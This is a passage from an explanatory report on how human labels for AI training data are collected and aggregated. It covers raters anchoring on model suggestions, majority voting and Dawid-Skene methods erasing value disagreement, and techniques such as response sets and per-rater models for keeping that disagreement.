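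One group worked without suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's labels as "Suggested tags", as "Suggested tags from AI", or already highlighted on the screen. A majority of the five raters also chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions, and between 81% and 87% with them. All five raters chose GPT-4's label 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% of the time when it was already highlighted.

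Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Raters given suggestions felt more confident than those without them, but they worked no faster and failed simple comprehension checks about as often. The effect also appeared with suggestions from Llama and with conversations from Boston.

Reviewing the model's labels changed what the data appeared to show about the speakers. Raters found four excerpts in which someone had based a decision on data when they worked without suggestions, and 19 when they saw the model's labels. The review also made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Its F1 score was 0.47 against independent raters and 0.79 against raters who had seen its labels. Testing the model on the reviewed labels would therefore partly compare it with its own output.

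Some of the changes may have been improvements, since a suggestion can help a tired rater notice something they missed. The experiment had no expert labels to compare with, so its results can't be used to tell. Specialists might also be harder to sway than crowdworkers. But the experiment shows that agreement among raters who have seen the same suggestion is poor evidence that the guidelines are clear. It is safer to have raters record their own label before they see the model's.

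### Contractors dismissed for using AI

Raters can also consult a model without telling anyone. In September 2026, Cox reported that companies supplying raters to OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for using AI in their work. One contractor said that people were let go for it "all the time", and another shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of his interviewees had worked for Mercor, which said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models and that anyone caught doing so is immediately removed from the project.

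The ban makes sense even though OpenAI uses judge models itself. The company can run its own model whenever it likes, and it pays people for judgments that the model might not make. If a contractor pastes in a chatbot's verdict, the company pays for a human label and gets a model's opinion. When it later checks a judge model against these labels, the judge will look more accurate than it is, as GPT-4 did in the experiment.

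Cox's sources do not show how many labels were affected. Some of OpenAI's projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, and reviewers have few good ways to tell when a contractor has used a model to do the work. They are not allowed to use AI detectors, which the internal instructions describe as unreliable, so they have to judge by writing style and speed. When a contractor only chooses between two answers, reviewers have little except speed to judge by, so model use is probably hardest to detect in the comparisons that train reward models.

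## How majority voting and adjudication make value disagreement look like error

The reviewers who look for secret AI use also check whether a contractor's labels are right. They need a correct answer to compare each label with, but most items don't come with one, so projects usually derive it from the raters' own labels. This works well when a dissenting rater has made a slip, but it also records a mistake when the rater has a different idea of what counts as hateful.

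### From several labels to one gold label

A typical project goes through five steps:

1. Several raters, often three, label each item.
2. The project reduces their labels to one, by a vote or by adjudication.
3. That label becomes the gold label, and models train on it.
4. The project scores each rater by how often they match the gold labels.
5. Low scorers get retraining or less influence on the result, or the project removes them.

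*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which involved people in labeling, writing or checking the data. Of the papers that had to combine several labels into one, 34% reported a majority vote, 14% had experts or other skilled raters decide, and 46% didn't explain their method clearly. Among papers with human raters, 13% reported removing people who repeatedly delivered poor work. Klie and colleagues write that one way to find such people is to measure how far each rater deviates from the majority. These figures depend on what researchers chose to report, one person classified all the papers, and companies may work differently.

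Some projects (9% in the same survey) instead score raters on control items, usually ones that experts have already labeled. This avoids judging raters by one another, but if a control item is contested, the score measures how close a rater's threshold is to the expert's.

Adjudication has the same strength and weakness as majority voting. An expert can catch a mistake that two of three raters made, which a vote can't do. But on a contested item, the expert also has to decide where to draw the line, and the gold label records only that decision.

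Sometimes raters resolve their disagreements themselves. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces an article for which the journalist Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former raters of Google's AI products. When two raters' scores differed, they held a consensus meeting. One rater said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli, a sociologist quoted in the article, warns that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the decision. The bullying claim is one rater's account, and a discussion can also uncover a real mistake. But unless the project keeps the original answers, anyone who checks the data later will see only that the two raters agreed.

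### A worked example without mistakes

Suppose raters sort posts into "hateful" and "merely offensive". By any reasonable standard, 30% of the posts are hateful and 30% are merely offensive. The other 40% are contested. Lenient raters, who make up 70% of the workforce, call the contested posts merely offensive, and strict raters, the other 30%, call them hateful. Nobody misreads a post or presses the wrong button. The project picks three raters at random for each post and takes their majority label as the gold label.

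On the clear posts, everyone matches the gold label. On a contested post, a lenient rater is outvoted only if both of the other raters are strict, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A strict rater is outvoted if both of the others are lenient, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Their accuracy scores are therefore:

lenient raters: 1 − 0.4 × 0.09 = 96.4%

strict raters: 1 − 0.4 × 0.49 = 80.4%

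If the project drops everyone who scores below 85%, all the strict raters go.

| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 83% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.66 | 1 |
| Contested posts with the gold label "hateful" | 22% | 0% |

The first figure in the table is 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.832. Agreement is now perfect, but the project corrected no mistakes because there were none.

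A strict rater and a careless one can get the same accuracy score. A rater with the lenient threshold who mislabeled 21% of posts at random would also score 80%. That rater needs to take more care, while the strict rater has applied one standard consistently to every post.

Adding raters, the usual remedy for careless mistakes, lowers the strict raters' score even though they have made no such mistakes. Their score falls to 74% with panels of five and approaches 60% with very large panels, because they then lose the vote on practically every contested post. It is also 60% if a single lenient expert adjudicates everything.

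Dropping posts instead of people has a similar effect. Klie and colleagues found 29 papers that filtered their data by agreement. If the project in the example kept only posts with a unanimous verdict, the contested share would fall from 40% to 20%, and 93% of the remaining contested posts would carry the lenient label.

If 70% of the raters were strict, the lenient ones would be dropped, because the arithmetic favors whichever group is larger. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers on data labeling and argue that majority voting silences minority perspectives, typically in favor of a Western, white and male one. The example implies that this outcome depends on whom projects recruit.

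The review also argues, too strongly, that a high agreement score requires eliminating divergent raters or labels. In the Twitter experiment, detailed criteria raised agreement sharply without anyone leaving. But Munir and colleagues are right that removing divergent raters or labels raises the score. A kappa of 1 doesn't show whether a project clarified its rules or dismissed the people who disagreed with them.

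### Dawid-Skene aggregation

A majority vote gives a careful rater and a careless one the same influence. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a more refined method, originally for errors in patients' records. It assumes that every item has one true label and that each rater has fixed error rates. If the labels are "hateful" and "offensive", each rater has two error rates, one for calling truly hateful posts offensive and one for calling truly offensive posts hateful.

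At the start, nobody knows the true labels or the error rates. The method estimates each from the other:

1. Take the majority label of each item as a provisional truth.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional truth to estimate that rater's error rates.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every item, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

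For an item with three raters, step 3 uses the formula

P(true label is k) ∝ p(k) × e₁(k) × e₂(k) × e₃(k)

Here p(k) is the estimated share of items whose true label is k, and e₁(k) is the estimated chance that the first rater would give the label they gave if the true label were k.

Dawid-Skene improves on majority voting when raters differ in care or skill. Suppose one rater is right 95% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and the two labels are equally common. If the two weaker raters outvote the better one, majority voting picks their label. Dawid-Skene compares odds of 0.95/0.05 = 19 for the better rater's label with (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 for the other, and so favors the better rater's label by more than eight to one.

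In the worked example, the strict raters lose more votes at the start, so the method gives them a higher error rate, which makes them lose still more. If every rater labels many posts, the method eventually estimates that the lenient raters make no errors and that the strict raters wrongly call about 56% of offensive posts hateful. A single lenient rater then outweighs two strict ones. As a result, only about 3% of contested posts, those that happened to get three strict raters, keep the label "hateful", compared with 22% under a simple majority vote.

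Dawid-Skene assumes that every post has one true label, and the error rates it estimates here best explain the data under that assumption. Munir and colleagues call the general habit of treating people as faulty measuring instruments the "noisy sensor" fallacy.

Published datasets seldom use the method. Klie and colleagues found only two papers that used it, although they cite research in which such methods produced better gold labels than voting. They also note that voting is often hard to outperform.

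### Accuracy scores and the people who receive them

Raters can lose their income over a score like the strict raters' 80%. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report released by the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) and the advocacy group TechEquity, contains some of the most detailed recent accounts. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them.

Only 14% of the workers said their employer had made it completely clear which metrics they had to meet to stay in good standing. Half found the metrics somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Employers or platforms had suspended 31% of them at some point, usually without pay. Several said nobody told them why a reviewer had rejected their work. A former worker for the platform Outlier called the projects "subjective but they like to say it is objective", and said a reviewer without expertise in the subject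 had marked their work down.

A rater in Texas said the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic expected 97% accuracy, based on documents that didn't cover the wide range of AI answers to be rated. If that figure measured agreement with a panel's majority, none of the raters in the worked example would reach it, including the lenient ones.

The union recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to take part. The metrics also covered speed, and the report doesn't explain how employers calculated accuracy. It therefore can't show how many people lost work because they held a minority view. But it suggests that a rater who gets a low score often can't find out whether they made mistakes or just disagreed.

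Raters who can't find this out have a good reason to give the answer they think is expected. Munir and colleagues describe "performative alignment", in which workers who fear not being paid suppress their own judgment and guess what the client wants. In the worked example, a strict rater who started labeling contested posts as offensive would raise their score from 80% to 96%. If all the strict raters did so, agreement would reach 100% without any raters being removed, and even the individual labels would not show that anyone had disagreed.

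### Disputed posts in HateXplain

Real datasets don't mark which posts are contested. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for signs of value disagreement in HateXplain, a public collection of 20,148 posts, each labeled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal.

The raters disagreed about 48.7% of the posts in the training set. In the test set, they disagreed about 950 posts, and for 405 of these (42.6%) they used only the labels "hate speech" and "offensive". All three raters thought these 405 posts were harmful but differed about how harmful. Raters disagreed most often about posts labeled offensive (67.9%), followed by hate speech (50.5%) and normal posts (35.5%).

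Muhumuza and colleagues take this as a sign that raters have different thresholds for hate. That is plausible, but the order of the labels could also explain part of the pattern. "Offensive" lies between the other two, so even random slips to a neighboring label would make it the most disputed category.

Their better evidence comes from the words raters highlighted to justify their labels. To measure overlap, the researchers divided the number of words both raters in a pair highlighted by the number that either did. Among pairs who split between "hate speech" and "offensive", the overlap was at least half in 58.2% of cases, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was about the same for these pairs (0.586) as for pairs who chose the same label (0.568).

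This makes it unlikely that most dissenters had skimmed the post, but they may have made other mistakes. If a post contains one slur, everybody will highlight it, including a rater who has misunderstood the definition of hate speech or clicked the wrong label.

The researchers also trained three versions of BERT, a small, old language model. The first learned from majority labels. The second learned from the split in votes, so a two-to-one vote counted as 67% and 33%. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged the outputs.

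| | Majority labels | Vote shares | Output per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on hate/offensive splits | 71% | 65% | 50% |

All three versions had an overall accuracy of about 69%, so this figure doesn't show the gap. The version trained on majority labels was also the most confident in its wrong answers on posts that split raters between "hate speech" and "offensive", so a platform using it would get little warning that people disagree about those posts.

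The test apparently treats the majority label as the right answer, which makes the low accuracy on disputed posts less surprising. In the worked example, a model that always answered "offensive" would match the majority on 70% of the posts that split a panel. No model could do better, because the majority label on those posts depends on which three raters the project happened to pick. The version with an output per rater had a further handicap because it averaged those outputs just before answering. As Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge, this combined the votes again. They conclude that the problem lies in the labels and that better training can't solve it.

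The study's main limit is that three raters per post are too few to separate differences in values from noise. A two-to-one split could mean that a third of people have a stricter threshold, or that one person misread the post. Slips alone could produce as much disagreement as the training set contains. If every post had one clear answer and each rater slipped on 20% of posts, choosing either wrong label equally often, about 49% of the posts would show a disagreement. A slip rate of 20% is high, and the highlighted words are evidence against it, but the paper's title still makes a stronger claim than its data support. The researchers acknowledge this limit and add that HateXplain has no information about the raters' backgrounds, which might help separate the two explanations.

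### Preference data with more than one accepted answer

Voting can also discard an answer that most people accept. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, while Malaysia was formed in 1963 with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either year can be reasonable, depending on what the person means by Malaysia. If a project keeps only the most popular answer as correct, a rater who prefers the other will look wrong.

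In the study, 20 Malaysians judged chatbot answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers and three raters. The raters marked each answer as acceptable or not, gave a short reason, and could accept as many answers as they liked.

For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had the support of two or more raters. Choosing a single winner would discard at least one of these answers. For one prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

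The researchers labeled the three answers to each prompt A, B and C. Picking one winner per prompt changed which of them looked most popular:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts won | 57 | 36 | 14 |
| Prompts with majority support | 79 | 80 | 73 |
| Total acceptances | 212 | 220 | 193 |

Answer A seems to win easily, although B had slightly more support by both of the other measures. However, 44 prompts had a tie for first place, and the paper does not report how it broke them. If the software took whichever tied answer came first alphabetically, that would account for part of A's lead.

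The 79% also needs to be compared with chance. The raters accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, two or more answers would have won majority support for about 80% of prompts. Fairly generous raters would therefore be expected to produce a figure close to 79%, whether or not they had coherent reasons. The written justifications are better evidence that the losing answers deserved their support, but the paper quotes only a few examples.

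Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and a real one wouldn't discard the losing answer outright, since two answers that raters like about equally can get similar scores. But in a comparison format without ties, such as NVIDIA's, a rater who would be happy with either answer still has to choose one. If the project then scores raters against the majority choice, half of these arbitrary choices may count as errors.

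### When a minority vote is a slip

For many labeling tasks, it is reasonable to treat a minority vote as a probable mistake. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) studied questions about images from car cameras, such as whether an object is a human being or is on a bicycle. The answers to such questions have little to do with a person's values.

Workers on a professional labeling platform answered "yes", "no" or "can't solve", taking about a second per question. One dataset had more than a million answers from 94 workers, and the other had about 176,000 from 18. Most questions had 5 to 12 answers. Only 4.2% of the answers in the larger dataset and 5.2% in the smaller one counted as minority votes. Every "can't solve" was counted as a minority vote, and these made up most of the 5.2%, so outright contradictions were even rarer.

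At such low rates, voting works well. If each worker had a 4.2% chance of mislabeling any image, independently of the others, a majority vote of three would be wrong about 0.5% of the time and a majority vote of five about 0.07%. Liao and colleagues prove that adding two more votes to an odd-sized panel never increases the risk of a wrong majority, as long as each vote is more likely to be right than wrong. In practice the risk is somewhat higher, because an unclear image can mislead several people at once.

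The timing of minority votes also suggests slips. In the larger dataset, controlling for image and worker, the risk of a minority vote fell and then rose over a worker's shift. People seem to need time to settle in and later get tired, but their idea of what a human being is presumably stays the same all day. The effect of time was not clear in the smaller dataset.

Workers differed in skill, but in the larger dataset, the image predicted minority votes better than the worker's identity did. Even on factual questions, then, workers are often outvoted because the picture is blurry.

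Liao and colleagues used these patterns to predict which planned answers would end up in the minority and cancel them in advance. In a simulation on the recorded data, this eliminated 35% of the repeated labels and preserved more than 99.9% of the majority verdicts. That is useful for labeling street scenes, but a company that applied the same method to hate speech would stop asking the strict raters about contested posts, and their judgments would go unrecorded.

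The study assumes a true answer in its theory, but the researchers acknowledge that they measure dissent against the majority because they have no independent record of what the images showed. The majority is a very good substitute for the truth when the question is whether an ordinary photograph shows a pedestrian, but a poorer one for emotions. Klie and colleagues cite estimates that 5.8% of the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects, are wrong, compared with up to 30% in GoEmotions, a collection of texts labeled by emotion. Some of the GoEmotions labels are surely careless, but the error rate depends on whose reading of a sentence counts as correct.

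Voting is also a fair way to reach a decision when a project can't wait for everyone to agree. Munir and colleagues used it for their own review, letting a paper through the first screening if at least two of three reviewers wanted to include it. A team can act on such a vote without concluding that the dissenting reviewer made a mistake, provided it keeps the dissenting verdict and doesn't use it to score that reviewer's accuracy.

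## Telling ambiguity, error and value disagreement apart

A dissenting label is much more useful if someone can work out why the rater gave it. Suppose three raters read the comment "Send them all home" without seeing the news story it appeared under. Two call it merely offensive and one calls it hateful. The dissenter may have clicked the wrong button. The raters may have pictured different targets, since "them" could be refugees or a losing football team. The guidelines may not cover calls for deportation. Or the raters may agree about all of this and still differ on how hostile a comment must be to count as hateful.

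Ambiguity, error and value disagreement need different remedies. A project can simply correct an error. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where there is too little context to tell what someone meant, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. More context helps with ambiguity, and a clearer rule helps with vagueness. If raters disagree because they hold different values, someone has to decide whose judgment should count.

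### Five questions about a disputed label

A project can narrow down the cause with five questions.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rater give the same label weeks later? | The judgment is settled, though it may be a settled misunderstanding | A slip, no firm view, or a changed standard |
| Does added context bring the labels together? | The item was ambiguous | Missing context was probably not the main cause |
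| Does a clearer rule bring them together? | The guidelines were vague, or raters are now setting their own values aside | Raters read the rule differently or resist it |
| Do the raters cite the same evidence? | They probably weigh it differently | One of them may have overlooked or misread something |
| Does discussion end the disagreement? | Someone had missed a point, or gave in | Values or thresholds probably differ |

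No answer is conclusive, so it is safer to combine several.

### Asking the same rater again

The strict rater and the careless rater in the previous section's example both matched the gold label about 80% of the time, but repeating the task can tell them apart. If they labeled the same posts again a month later, the strict rater would repeat every label. The careless rater, who mislabels 21% of posts at random, would repeat only about 67% of them (0.79² + 0.21²).

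Real raters fall somewhere in between. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), raters scored images of events, then scored them again five months later. A rater's two sets of scores correlated at 0.788 on average, compared with 0.673 between different raters. If raters had differed only because of random variation in their own scoring, the two figures should have been about the same. The gap suggests that raters also differed consistently in how they read the images.

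A rater who misunderstands a definition will pass this test by making the same mistake twice. A changed label doesn't always mean carelessness. In *Let's agree to disagree* (2019), two raters whose labels had shifted both reported clinical retraining, which may explain the change. The work itself can also change raters, so experience may explain some of the differences between the two rounds in the study by Markiewicz and colleagues.

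The changes a rater makes between rounds can help explain the inconsistency. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) examines one person's labels for passages of ancient myths, made in rounds months apart. In one myth, 60% of the changed labels matched the label of a neighboring passage, compared with 25% expected by chance. The rater seems to have had a fairly steady idea of the sequence of events but been unsure where one part ended and the next began. A rule about boundaries would probably help more than better label definitions. The other two myths had too few changes to show whether they followed the same pattern.

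### Adding context or a clearer rule

*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested whether different causes respond to different remedies. People rated how similar two words were or how toxic an online comment was. The researchers measured how unsure each person felt about an item separately from how much people disagreed. They added context to items that left individuals unsure. For items people disagreed on, they had a group discuss the item and write new guidelines.

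In the 10% of items with the most ambiguity, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. In the 10% with the most disagreement, the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs but only 11.2% for comments. The smaller reduction for comments may be because values matter more in judging toxicity than in comparing words, or just because the guidelines for comments were less useful.

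Adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2.06% for word pairs and 3.54% for comments. Without context, raters who don't know who "them" refers to may all give a cautious middle score. Once they learn that the comment is about refugees, they can become more certain and their scores can move further apart. Disagreement after raters see the context may therefore reflect a difference in values that the ambiguity had hidden.

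A project that tries this should also have raters rate some disputed items again with nothing added, because extreme disagreement tends to shrink on a second rating anyway, as it probably did with the Estonian texts.

A more basic weakness of the test with a clearer rule is that, under prescriptive guidelines, a rule can end a disagreement about labels whether the raters had misunderstood the task or held different values. To find out which, a project can introduce the rule and then ask raters which label it requires and which label they would choose personally. If all three raters now say that the rule requires labelling "Send them all home" as hateful, but two personally think it is only offensive, they still differ in values even though their labels match.

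### Comparing reasons

When raters disagree, those who cite different evidence may have read the item differently, while those who cite the same evidence are more likely to have different thresholds for applying the label. The words raters highlighted in HateXplain recorded the evidence they cited, but these highlights couldn't rule out mistakes.

In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four raters judged 500 pairs of statements, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, which produced 1,933 labels with explanations. In one pair, the first statement was "yeah i can believe that" and the second was "I agree with what you said." Two raters thought the first implied the second, and two thought it neither implied nor contradicted it. Both readings make sense because people say "I can believe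 that" either to agree with something or merely to call it plausible.

Raters labeled items and explained each label. Two months later, they judged whether everyone's explanations, including their own, supported the labels, without being told who wrote them. If a rater rejects their own earlier reason, the label was probably a mistake. If others accept a reason for a label they didn't choose, both labels may be legitimate. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses this data to estimate item difficulty separately from stable differences between raters, which isn't possible with a single round of labels.

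The method takes a lot of work because each explanation needs four further judgments. It may also favor people who write well, because a persuasive explanation can make a careless label look more reasonable than a sound label that is explained clumsily.

Discussion has a similar problem, since the more forceful rater can win. Raters should record their labels before the discussion and again privately afterwards, with the reason for any change. "I hadn't noticed that the story was about refugees" is good evidence of an oversight, while "I didn't want to hold everyone up" suggests that the rater gave in to the group.

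### Response sets

When raters must pick a single label, known as forced choice, they can disagree even if they see an item the same way. For example, two raters may both think "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable labels for a sarcastic reply, but pick different ones. A response set instead lets each rater mark every label they consider reasonable. The Malaysian raters in the previous section did something similar when they accepted several chatbot answers.

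*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forced choice can also make a developer pick the wrong judge model. In the paper, "rating indeterminacy" means that a rater can find more than one rating correct.

Suppose human raters label 100 chatbot replies. They agree that 40 are not toxic and 20 are toxic. They consider both labels reasonable for the other 40, but when forced to choose, they all pick "not toxic". Judge A matches the humans on the 60 clear replies but rates only "not toxic" as reasonable for the other 40. Judge B gets five of the clear replies wrong. It rates both labels as reasonable for the other 40, but picks "toxic" when forced to choose.

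| Agreement with the human raters | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-choice labels | 100% | 55% |
| Removals, if "toxic" only has to be reasonable | 60% | 95% |
| Removals, if "toxic" has to be the only reasonable label | 100% | 95% |

A cautious platform that removes any reply people could reasonably call toxic should use Judge B. The forced-choice score strongly favors Judge A, which would leave 40 of those replies up. A more permissive platform would do slightly better with Judge A. Response sets let each platform see which judge suits its policy.

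Forced-choice labels don't contain enough information to work out afterwards which other labels a rater would have accepted. If seven of ten raters choose "not toxic", anywhere from none to all seven might also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that the full set of labels each rater finds reasonable can be recovered only if the task tells raters what to do when several labels seem right. The simplest fix is to add a "maybe" option, defined as the answer to give when both labels are reasonable, or a tie option for comparisons.

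Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected with forced choice performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small second to last under forced choice, but Mistral Small ranked first with response sets.

The human response sets in these experiments were simulated because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers varied the assumed share of raters who chose one label but would also have accepted the other. On toxicity, Sonnet was the better judge if none of the people who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", but Mistral Small was better once about 30% would have. The researchers defend this range by noting that the share was between 4% and 44% for the judge models, but people may behave differently. A developer can check by collecting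 both forced choices and response sets for a small sample. In the simulations, 100 items were enough to recover most of the benefit.

### Recording which rule the rater applied

A label also doesn't show whether the rater used the guidelines. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes guideline-centered annotation, in which raters record the rules that apply to an item instead of choosing a label. The researchers convert the rules into labels afterwards. For example, if the guidelines count quotations as objective, the rater records only that a sentence is a quotation.

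The study had four raters and 200 sentences from news articles. Two raters labeled each sentence as subjective or objective in the usual way, with 12 written rules to consult. The other two saw the rules without the labels and recorded which rules applied to each sentence.

| | Raters chose a label | Raters recorded rules |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha for the labels, first 100 sentences | 0.54 | 0.46 |
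| Alpha for the labels, second 100 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Alpha for the rules, first and second 100 | Not recorded | 0.29 and 0.39 |
| Time per 100 sentences | About 60 minutes | About 150 minutes |

The two annotators who recorded rules chose different ones in 115 cases, but in 66 of these both rules led to the same label. Under the usual method, those 66 would have counted as agreement. They could become disagreements if the project later changed the label attached to one of the rules.

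In the other 49 cases, the raters chose different labels, and the rules they cited help diagnose why. Two raters who cite different rules may need guidance on which one takes priority. If they cite the same rule for opposite reasons, its wording is probably unclear, though this method would reveal that only if a rater left a comment. After discussion, the pair settled on one rater's choice in 72 of the 115 cases, combined their rules in 15 and agreed on a different rule in 25. The last group suggests that both raters had originally chosen the wrong rule in a fair number of cases.

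The raters who chose labels said they increasingly relied on their own criteria and consulted the rules mainly for difficult sentences. They may have learned the rules well enough not to need them, but the labels alone can't confirm this.

With only two people per method, the small differences in label agreement mean little. The extra time matters more, because taking 90 seconds per sentence instead of 36 would more than double the cost of a large project. A company could limit that cost by recording rules only for disputed items and a random sample. It would then have at least part of the record that Facebook lacked when it tried to trace removals after the Öcalan case.

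### Medical experts and fact-checkers

Some disagreements are about facts. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) tested whether experts or published sources could settle such disagreements about chatbot answers on cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. A first group of medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers checked 1,741 short sections containing factual claims. They unanimously identified an error in only six.

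The researchers then had GPT-5 look for errors and sent 834 sections for adjudication, mostly because the first raters disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. Medical experts judged each section from their training, then read the earlier comments and could revise their verdict. Fact-checkers looked for published evidence about the section and the comments. Some sections went to two adjudicators of the same type. The second alpha in the table is calculated from the published counts.

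| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two adjudicators | 81% | 67% |
| Alpha | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Share of confirmed errors that a single first rater had found | 21% | 20% |
| Share of confirmed errors that GPT-5 had found | 71% | 80% |

Both types of adjudicator confirmed many errors that the first raters had missed, so unanimous approval was poor evidence that a section was correct. But the adjudicators barely agreed beyond chance. The kappa paradox again partly explains this, because they found an error in most of the disputed sections.

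When the two adjudicators, a medical expert and a fact-checker, disagreed, the expert was the one who saw an error about twice as often. Experts may notice a dangerous omission that no published source addresses directly. The earlier comments may also have persuaded them more easily, since fact-checkers had to look for independent evidence. In 12% of their judgments, the experts wanted more research before deciding, which suggests missing information rather than a firm difference of opinion.

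Some of the "missed" errors came from the instructions. The first raters didn't have to verify references, so a rater who ignored a false citation had followed the rules. The experts, however, were told that a nonexistent publication could count as a minor inaccuracy. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that their design can't separate slips from real disagreement. A good next step would be to have the same adjudicators judge some sections again under identical instructions.

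### Labels that keep the disagreement

When disagreement remains after these tests, a project can store it as a label distribution, the share of raters who chose each label. "Send them all home" would then be labeled 33% hateful and 67% offensive instead of just offensive.

A distribution of labels is informative only with many raters. If 30% of a population would call a post hateful, a random panel of three will include none of those people 34% of the time (0.7³). The standard error of the estimated share is about 26 percentage points with three raters and 5 with 100. DICES, a dataset on chatbot safety that Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, was an early attempt to collect enough labels. One part contains 350 conversations, each rated by more than 100 people in the United States. It includes information about the raters' backgrounds, so researchers can compare groups and try different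 ways of combining the labels. Collecting so many labels is expensive, and a large panel can still be unrepresentative.

A distribution of labels also doesn't show who gave each label. If the same 30% of raters object to every contested post, they are probably applying a stricter standard. If different raters object each time, slips or personal sensitivities are more likely causes. Both patterns can produce the same distributions, so datasets should keep each rater's labels under an anonymous ID.

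### Models that predict individual raters

Individual labels can be used to train a model to predict how each rater would judge a new item. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built an influential early version with BERT. The main part of the model learned from everyone's labels, and a small separate output for each rater learned that rater's habits. They trained it on 27,665 social media posts labeled for hate speech by 18 raters, usually about three per post.

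The model predicted the majority label by taking a vote among its 18 outputs. It reached an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on majority labels, and took only slightly longer to train. Majority labels can be inconsistent because similar posts go to different panels, even though each rater may have been consistent. On six emotions in another dataset, the results were mixed, partly because some raters had labeled too few examples. A similar design did not solve the problem with disputed posts in HateXplain.

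The more useful result was that the model's outputs were more divided when it was wrong about the majority view. The researchers measured uncertainty by multiplying the share of outputs predicting "hateful" by the share predicting "not hateful", which gives 0 when all outputs agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. This score averaged 0.049 when the model was right about the majority view and 0.170 when it was wrong, roughly equivalent to one and four outputs out of 18 differing from the rest. A platform could send posts with a high score to a human reviewer.

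In *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022), a developer specifies the composition of a jury, such as how many members should be women or belong to a targeted group. The model predicts how raters matching that description would vote and combines the predicted votes. When content moderators chose their own juries, the choice changed 14% of the classifications.

Recent work relies more on large language models. The Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) competition compares methods on shared datasets. In 2023, its organizers still considered it an open question whether modeling individual raters was useful, according to *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023). The 2025 edition tested this separately, with one task to predict the distribution of labels and another to predict each rater's label (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). Fifteen teams submitted predictions for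 datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and the inference task from *VariErr NLI*.

A model can predict the distribution of labels correctly while getting individual raters wrong. Suppose only the first of three raters finds a reply ironic, and the model predicts that only the second does. The predicted distribution is exactly right, but the predictions for the first two raters are wrong. For graded scales, the organizers also measured how far off a prediction was. Four raters scored how similar "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are in meaning, on a scale from −5 to 5. They gave −3, −1, 4 and 5, so the average of 1.25 was more than two points away from every rater's score.

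Several teams showed a language model examples of a rater's earlier labels and had it predict the next one. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, found that this worked well for individual raters and that combining the predictions also gave competitive label distributions. This partly answers the question from 2023. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) extends the approach to raters' explanations, so that a model generates a reason that fits a particular rater's view.

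Another team added details such as age, gender and nationality, and found that nationality and ethnicity helped most, but warned about relying on them. The warning is sensible because a model could predict a stereotype of a group instead of a person's judgment. Modeling individuals also doesn't separate values from error. If a rater habitually misreads sarcasm, an accurate model of that rater will reproduce the mistake.

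### Someone still has to decide

One objection to keeping rater disagreement is that a platform must either remove a comment like "Send them all home" or leave it up, even when raters are split.

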